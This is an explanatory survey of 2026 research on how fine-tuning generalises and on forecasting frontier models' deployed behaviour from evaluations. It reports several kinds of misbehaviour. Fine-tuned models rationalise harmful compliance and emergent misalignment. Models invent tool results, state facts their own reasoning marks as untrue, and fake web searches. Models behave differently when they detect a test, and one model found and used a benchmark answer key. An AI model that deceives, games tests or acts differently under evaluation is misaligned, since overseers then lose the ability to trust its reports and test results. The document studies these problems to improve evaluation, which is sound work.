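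Results in biology were different. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained over 100 models to predict the effects of DNA variants, find drug targets and infer what proteins do. Their shifted tests used molecular networks, a disease and species absent from training. On the DNA task, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from about 68% to 90% on familiar networks within 16 passes through the training data. On new networks it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell to 68% by the 32nd. Adding data was safer than adding passes. When they increased the protein examples from 4,000 to 20,000 and trained for one pass, scores on both familiar and new species improved before levelling off.

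These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ren and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on their maths data, and it improved slightly or got worse on every test. Long solutions with trial and error are harder to fit than short answers, so they may need more repetition. The distribution shifts also differ, since some habits that help with maths also help with code and science questions, while a new disease may involve a different mechanism. In both studies, the score on the training task would have been a poor guide to when to stop training.

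### The solutions and the model that learns from them

Ren and his co-authors kept the training procedure fixed and changed the solutions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Training data | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
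| Same solutions, final write-up only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same questions, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Number game with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps. Training on them nearly halved the coding score, so an experiment that used only this dataset would have made SFT look hopeless.

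In both the number game and the card game in Chu's experiment, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yet SFT on the number game improved the model's performance in maths, coding and science. The number game's solutions contained false starts, checks and corrections, and Ren and colleagues think the model learned these procedures rather than facts about arithmetic. Chu's SFT examples had no such long reasoning. The tests also differed, since nobody checked whether Ren's model could play the number game under a changed rule.

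The procedures helped only models that could already use them. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH500, another set of maths problems, from 77.8% to 91.5%. It raised the accuracy of InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but reasons less well, only from 53.7% to 54.5%, so a larger base model is not always a stronger one. Small models tended to copy the length of the solutions without gaining their benefits. They still wrote long answers late in training, while larger models' answers became shorter as their accuracy recovered.

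### Removing the hardest examples

If RL generalises better because it ignores prompts the model can't solve, then removing those prompts should improve SFT. Lu and colleagues tested this with vision-language models. They sampled eight answers to each training example and labelled the example easy if all were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They trained on different subsets.

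The main tests used 100 ImageNet classes, with artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) as the shifted data. The last column below also includes two tests on shifted data in which the model finds the object that a phrase describes. All figures are accuracies in per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of four shifted tests |
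|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 59.1 |
| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 61.1 |

The paper gives the last average as 62.1, but its four scores average 61.1. Filtered SFT beats GRPO with either average, and on ImageNet it took about a fifth as long as GRPO, including the time to sort the examples.

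Only 13.5% of the ImageNet examples were hard. Even when hard examples made up 5% of the training data, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 3.7 points lower than with none. Hard examples also produced larger gradients than the others, so each one changed the model more. A likely reason is that when a model has no way of reaching an answer, it can fit that answer only by memorising it, as it would a wrong label.

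On ImageNet-R, however, every method in the table reduced the model's accuracy, so filtered SFT "surpassed" RL only by losing less accuracy. Most runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Lu and her co-authors trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R and SFT on medium examples scored 45.0%.

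The result also seems to conflict with *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, in which harder examples reduce the part of the error due to shift. The definition of "hard" may explain the difference. Examples that a model gets wrong on all eight attempts probably include ambiguous and mislabelled ones, from which it learns nothing useful about any distribution.

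### RL and SFT on the same data

RL did better in the most direct comparison. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained SFT and RL versions of two base models on identical data. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on everyday reasoning questions (CommonsenseQA) fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL. On school science questions (SciQ), its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 79.4% after SFT and rose to 90.7% after RL.

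Two details complicate the comparison. The SFT models also scored no higher than the RL models on any maths test, so some of their deficit may reflect weaker training rather than poorer transfer. RL raised the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA, but the base model's score was at chance level for five-option questions, and it may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the expected form.

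Shi et al. then compared the models' internal activity using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. Switching off a small set of features that RL had strengthened made the RL model generalise worse, and amplifying them improved the base model. These results support the idea that RL transfers well partly because it preserves more of what the model already had.

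Results from other matched comparisons vary. With the same base model, questions and number of updates, Ren and colleagues found that SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests, though the two runs did not use equal amounts of computation. In biology, Fesser and colleagues split eight passes between SFT and RL, and got the best results on new data from one to three passes of SFT followed by RL. On the DNA task, such a mixture reached about 78% on new networks, compared with about 71% for SFT alone. RL alone also did worse than the mixture. An RL pass takes more computation than an SFT pass, so this comparison favours RL somewhat.

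None of these studies supports the slogan as a general law, but they agree that the starting checkpoint matters greatly. RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and SFT on reasoning needs one that can use the procedures it copies. The studies also agree that success on the training task is a poor way to choose between methods. In Lu's table, for example, ordinary SFT had the highest ImageNet accuracy but the lowest average under shift. RL looks safer by default, but SFT can match or beat it with good solutions, enough training and the removal of hopeless examples.

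### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored" (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other teams later produced it with different narrow datasets, including risky financial advice.

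The training data for a model fine-tuned on insecure code fit two patterns, "write insecure code" and "give harmful answers", and the model learned the broader one. This isn't classical overfitting, because the model may do equally well on new examples of the training task. Testing on held-out code can't show which pattern the model learned, since both predict insecure code. Goal misgeneralisation in game-playing agents has the same structure.

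Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on narrow datasets and found that, in most cases, a lower loss on the narrow task went with more harmful answers elsewhere. A developer who tracked only that loss would miss the harm. The team also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted the financial advice equally well with less damage to other behaviour, but found no clear example.

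Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even without harmful training data. Zhang and her co-authors also used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too, which suggests that part of the effect is the loss of earlier safety training. Language models scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmlessness, and the scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. The models' internal response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of this variation, so it may be possible to predict some of the misalignment before training, but only for questions that someone thinks to test.

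Training on the maths solutions in Ren's experiments had a similar side effect. Models trained on the full reasoning complied with harmful requests much more often, although nothing in the maths was harmful. In 67.3% of responses, they justified answering to themselves, for example by calling the request educational. The figure was 31.0% after training on the final write-ups alone and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. The same training improved coding and science, so a developer who tested only those subjects would have judged it a success.

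### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He wanted to explain why they did so well on difficult tests yet made baffling mistakes in use, such as fixing one bug by introducing a second, then fixing the second by bringing back the first.

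Part of Sutskever's explanation is that developers want good scores at release, so they design RL tasks that resemble the tests. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more extreme.

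The analogy explains how a model can score highly and still perform poorly elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that models and people differ. The first student is a person who generalises badly because of narrow training, and a model trained as narrowly might fail for the same reason. Sutskever's stronger argument is about the amount of data. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of what a model reads in pretraining and knows much less but, in Sutskever's view, understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes.

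The 2026 experiments on unfamiliar tasks support neither extreme. In biology, further training on familiar cases made models worse at new ones, as the analogy predicts. But training Qwen3-14B on 20,000 rounds of a simple number game almost tripled its score in competition maths and improved its coding. That is far more transfer than we would expect from the first student's story. Pretraining had covered maths and code, so the game may have taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

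None of these experiments included people or frontier models, so they can't establish how the two compare. A direct comparison would require giving both the same brief practice on a task new to both, then changing the task. The evidence for the claim is stronger on how much data models need than on how far their learning transfers.

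## Predicting the deployed behaviour of frontier models from evaluations

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a developer needs to know how often it will deceive users, help with crimes or damage files. These rates are averages over the target distribution, which depends partly on the model. Even a test that uses realistic requests can therefore give inaccurate estimates of these rates after release.

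### What a frontier model meets in use

A language model's input includes its own earlier output, and an agent's input also includes the results of its actions. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, its input then includes an error message, which an agent that kept the file would never see. Two models given the same task soon face different inputs. Users also change their requests to suit what a new model can do.

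Long tasks make small error rates matter more. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step, independently of other steps. It gets through 10 steps without such a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 200 steps only about 13% of the time.

A layer of software, which developers call the harness or scaffold, also sits between the model and its users. It controls which instructions and tools the model gets, how much of the earlier conversation it can see, and when it must stop. Changing the harness changes the model's inputs, so the harness helps determine the target distribution.

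The standard of success can also change between evaluation and deployment. On SWE-bench Verified, automatic tests check a model's code, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to accept it. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review agents' code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that many of the pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

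### One model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. As reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September 2026. These are some of its scores at different settings for how much it reasons before acting:

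| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

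OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

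OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so the higher score is probably the better guide to those products. The lower score may be the better guide for a company whose software discards the model's reasoning. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing models under equal conditions and now reports both scores. Comparing scores across harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

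Coding agents show smaller but substantial effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Prompt wording mattered much less on GPQA-Diamond, where a model only has to answer 198 multiple-choice science questions. An open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and sampling settings, a range that chance could explain.

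The effect of a harness depends on the model, so a fixed correction for each harness wouldn't solve the problem. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models from a public leaderboard that runs the same model in several scaffolds. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, moving from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one improved some models and made others worse. The ranking of models changed substantially between scaffolds on most benchmarks. The researchers call this a first pass, in which an AI model carried out the data analysis under their guidance.

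Other evidence suggests that the harness can affect token use far more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. This also makes it hard to define an equal test. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gave each model the same token budget in every scaffold, but notes that this may have been too little for the commercial scaffolds.

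### Replaying recent conversations

One way to get closer to the target distribution is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI published in June 2026 and revised in July. It works in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
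2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the predicted rate after release.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the rates.

The source distribution is recent use of the old model, and the target distribution is future use of the new one. The two should be close if users keep making similar requests. The method covers only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how a user would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

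Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases: the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and API use, so the rates describe only part of the models' deployed behaviour.

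### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are five of their results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
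| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for all the releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

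Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is probably partly because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which would also be visible in last month's figures. A better test is whether the simulation beats simpler forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered two such comparisons for GPT-5.4. One baseline assumes each rate will stay the same as in the last release. The other, Challenging Prompts, estimates rates from prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, and covers only the nine kinds of disallowed content.

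| Version of the forecasts | Better than the last release's rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values come from tests on the average score over all categories. Only the March forecasts were complete before release, and they did not significantly support either comparison. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the baselines, both favouring the simulation. Williams and colleagues say the final advantage over Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory.

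The simulation did better where rates changed. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the last release's rate was. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, but they don't know beforehand which ones they will be. Over three releases, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, while the Challenging Prompts baseline got 7 right. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremism, where its prompts had produced no failures from any model, so it predicted no change.

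To locate the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves users, and report that they have since fixed this. The change from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's contributed less error. That is encouraging, but the two models served similar users in a similar product, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large change in capabilities.

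The audit for new misbehaviour had one success, which was that using GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release, even though GPT-5 hadn't done it. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new kinds of misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new kind the team knew of in these releases.

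### Simulating the tools

Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites, and their state at the time of the original conversation is usually gone. Letting an untested model act on the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaked data or damaging changes.

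Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulating model received the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

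The judge and the tool simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, which gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. The original conversation is also a less useful guide when a new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

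### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the results with rates from real use.

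The forecasts broadly separated rare failures from common ones. For 95% of them, the error was at most a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could correspond to an actual rate between about 1 and 110 in 100,000. In Williams and colleagues' comparison for three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The error increased only moderately when the grader could not see the models' private reasoning, which an outside auditor would not have either.

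For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat had no more than two user messages. Old conversations seem usable for predicting behaviour in ordinary chat but poor for predicting how models behave as agents.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong in their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, on the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may indicate how a model will behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday failures. If the second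 explanation is right, the agreement would provide little evidence about rare and serious failures.

### A shift that the model can detect

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently, so its test results may not carry over to real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It may appear in the model's written reasoning, or researchers may infer it from the model's internal activity.

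Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The distance between conventional tests and real use is at least 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, by Ben-David and colleagues' classifier-based estimate. The distance between replayed conversations and real use is about 0.003 with this detector, although it might be larger with a better one. The comparison also favoured replay, because GPT-5.2 had written both the real and the replayed replies.

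A model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment doesn't prove that it acts on the difference. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts stronger evidence from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may not extend beyond tests.

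Models probably recognise tests more often than they say they do. Anthropic found internal signs that a model thought it was being tested on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations. Recognising a test can also inflate a model's measured ability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

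Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential for a behaviour as

rate in test-like contexts − rate in contexts like real use

with the same tasks in both. For a rate of misbehaviour, this is the shift gap with the sign reversed. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer wants assurance that the rate in use is below 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the true rate is 25%, and the reassuring result is wrong. Running more tests of the same kind can't reveal this, because they all sample the first rate. The 20 points are an assumption for illustration. Measuring the differential requires a convincing imitation of real use, which may not exist for scenarios that could occur only in a test.

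### What no test can sample

A test has to be safe even if the model fails it. Evaluators can't give an untrusted model control of a power grid to see whether it causes a blackout. They have to use a copy of the grid, remove the model's ability to do damage, or stop the model before the harmful step. A deployed model may operate the real system without these precautions. Those conditions have zero probability under the test distribution, so there are no test results from them for importance weighting to reweight.

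Tests can still be useful despite this argument. A test that closely copies deployment conditions may predict behaviour well enough, and a developer can first release a model to a few users, with limited permissions and human monitoring. But a limited release only shows how the model behaves within those limits. If it behaves differently when it has real power, the first evidence may be an actual failure.

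Rare failures are hard to find even when every condition is safe to test. Suppose that each conversation independently has a chance p of a serious failure. The chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluation finds no failures in 100,000 representative conversations, the failure rate in deployment could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. If it finds none in a million, there could still be 3,000 failures in a billion. Lowering that bound to 100 would take about 30 million conversations without a failure.

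These bounds assume that the grader never misses a failure. If it catches only half of them, the first bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. Unknown kinds of failure are harder to rule out, because an auditor may need several examples before noticing a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds with a rate above about 2.9 in 100,000. If a perfect grader found no instances of a known failure in a sample of that size, the bound would be about 0.4 in 100,000.

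Evaluators can look for rare failures more efficiently by choosing conversations where failures are more likely, then weighting the results to correct for that choice. This works only if they have some idea which conversations those are. If a new tool makes a new failure possible, conversations from before the tool existed may never trigger it. OpenAI therefore describes the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement.

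The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which current evaluation methods can give unreliable assessments of how AI behaves in the real world. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that the report doesn't provide a method for deciding which safety claims hold despite this gap. Whether a claim holds seems to depend on the behaviour it covers. OpenAI's forecasts of common misbehaviour in ordinary chat were typically within a factor of two, but this work has no comparable measurement for rare failures or new abilities.

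### Testing systems as well as models

If behaviour depends on the harness and the users, evaluators could test the whole system instead of the model alone. In Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, the argument starts from the formula

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the deployed behaviour, M the model, S the scaffold and C the context of use. Suppose one hospital passes questions about drug interactions straight to a model. Another uses the same model, but its software requires the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The first system answers at once and the second asks for the missing facts. No test of the model alone can tell which of these behaviours a patient will get.

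The same paper found that none of 16 benchmarks scores whether an answer helps the user check it. It also compared three frontier models in four scaffolds, using 180 transcripts. Instructions to help the user verify answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A developer who tested the scaffold with one model could therefore be wrong about how another would behave in it.

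The formula shows that a model's score can't determine its deployed behaviour exactly, but the score may still predict that behaviour well. On many image benchmarks, for example, source accuracy closely predicts accuracy under shift without determining it. Whether a model-level test is good enough for a given purpose has to be measured case by case.

System tests also have practical drawbacks. Testing ten models in twenty harnesses for fifty uses would take 10,000 evaluations, and a developer doesn't know every product that other companies will build on its model. Epoch AI adds that tailoring the harness to each model makes models hard to compare and risks tuning the harness to the benchmark, which is a form of test reuse.

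Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the scaffold by the purpose of the test. To predict performance in use, evaluators should test the model with the scaffold that people will use. To find out the most a model can do, they should try several scaffolds and take the best result. The second approach is safer for dangerous abilities, but it still gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, since somebody may later build a better scaffold.

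A system's test result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffolding, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models. The models' scores improved significantly.
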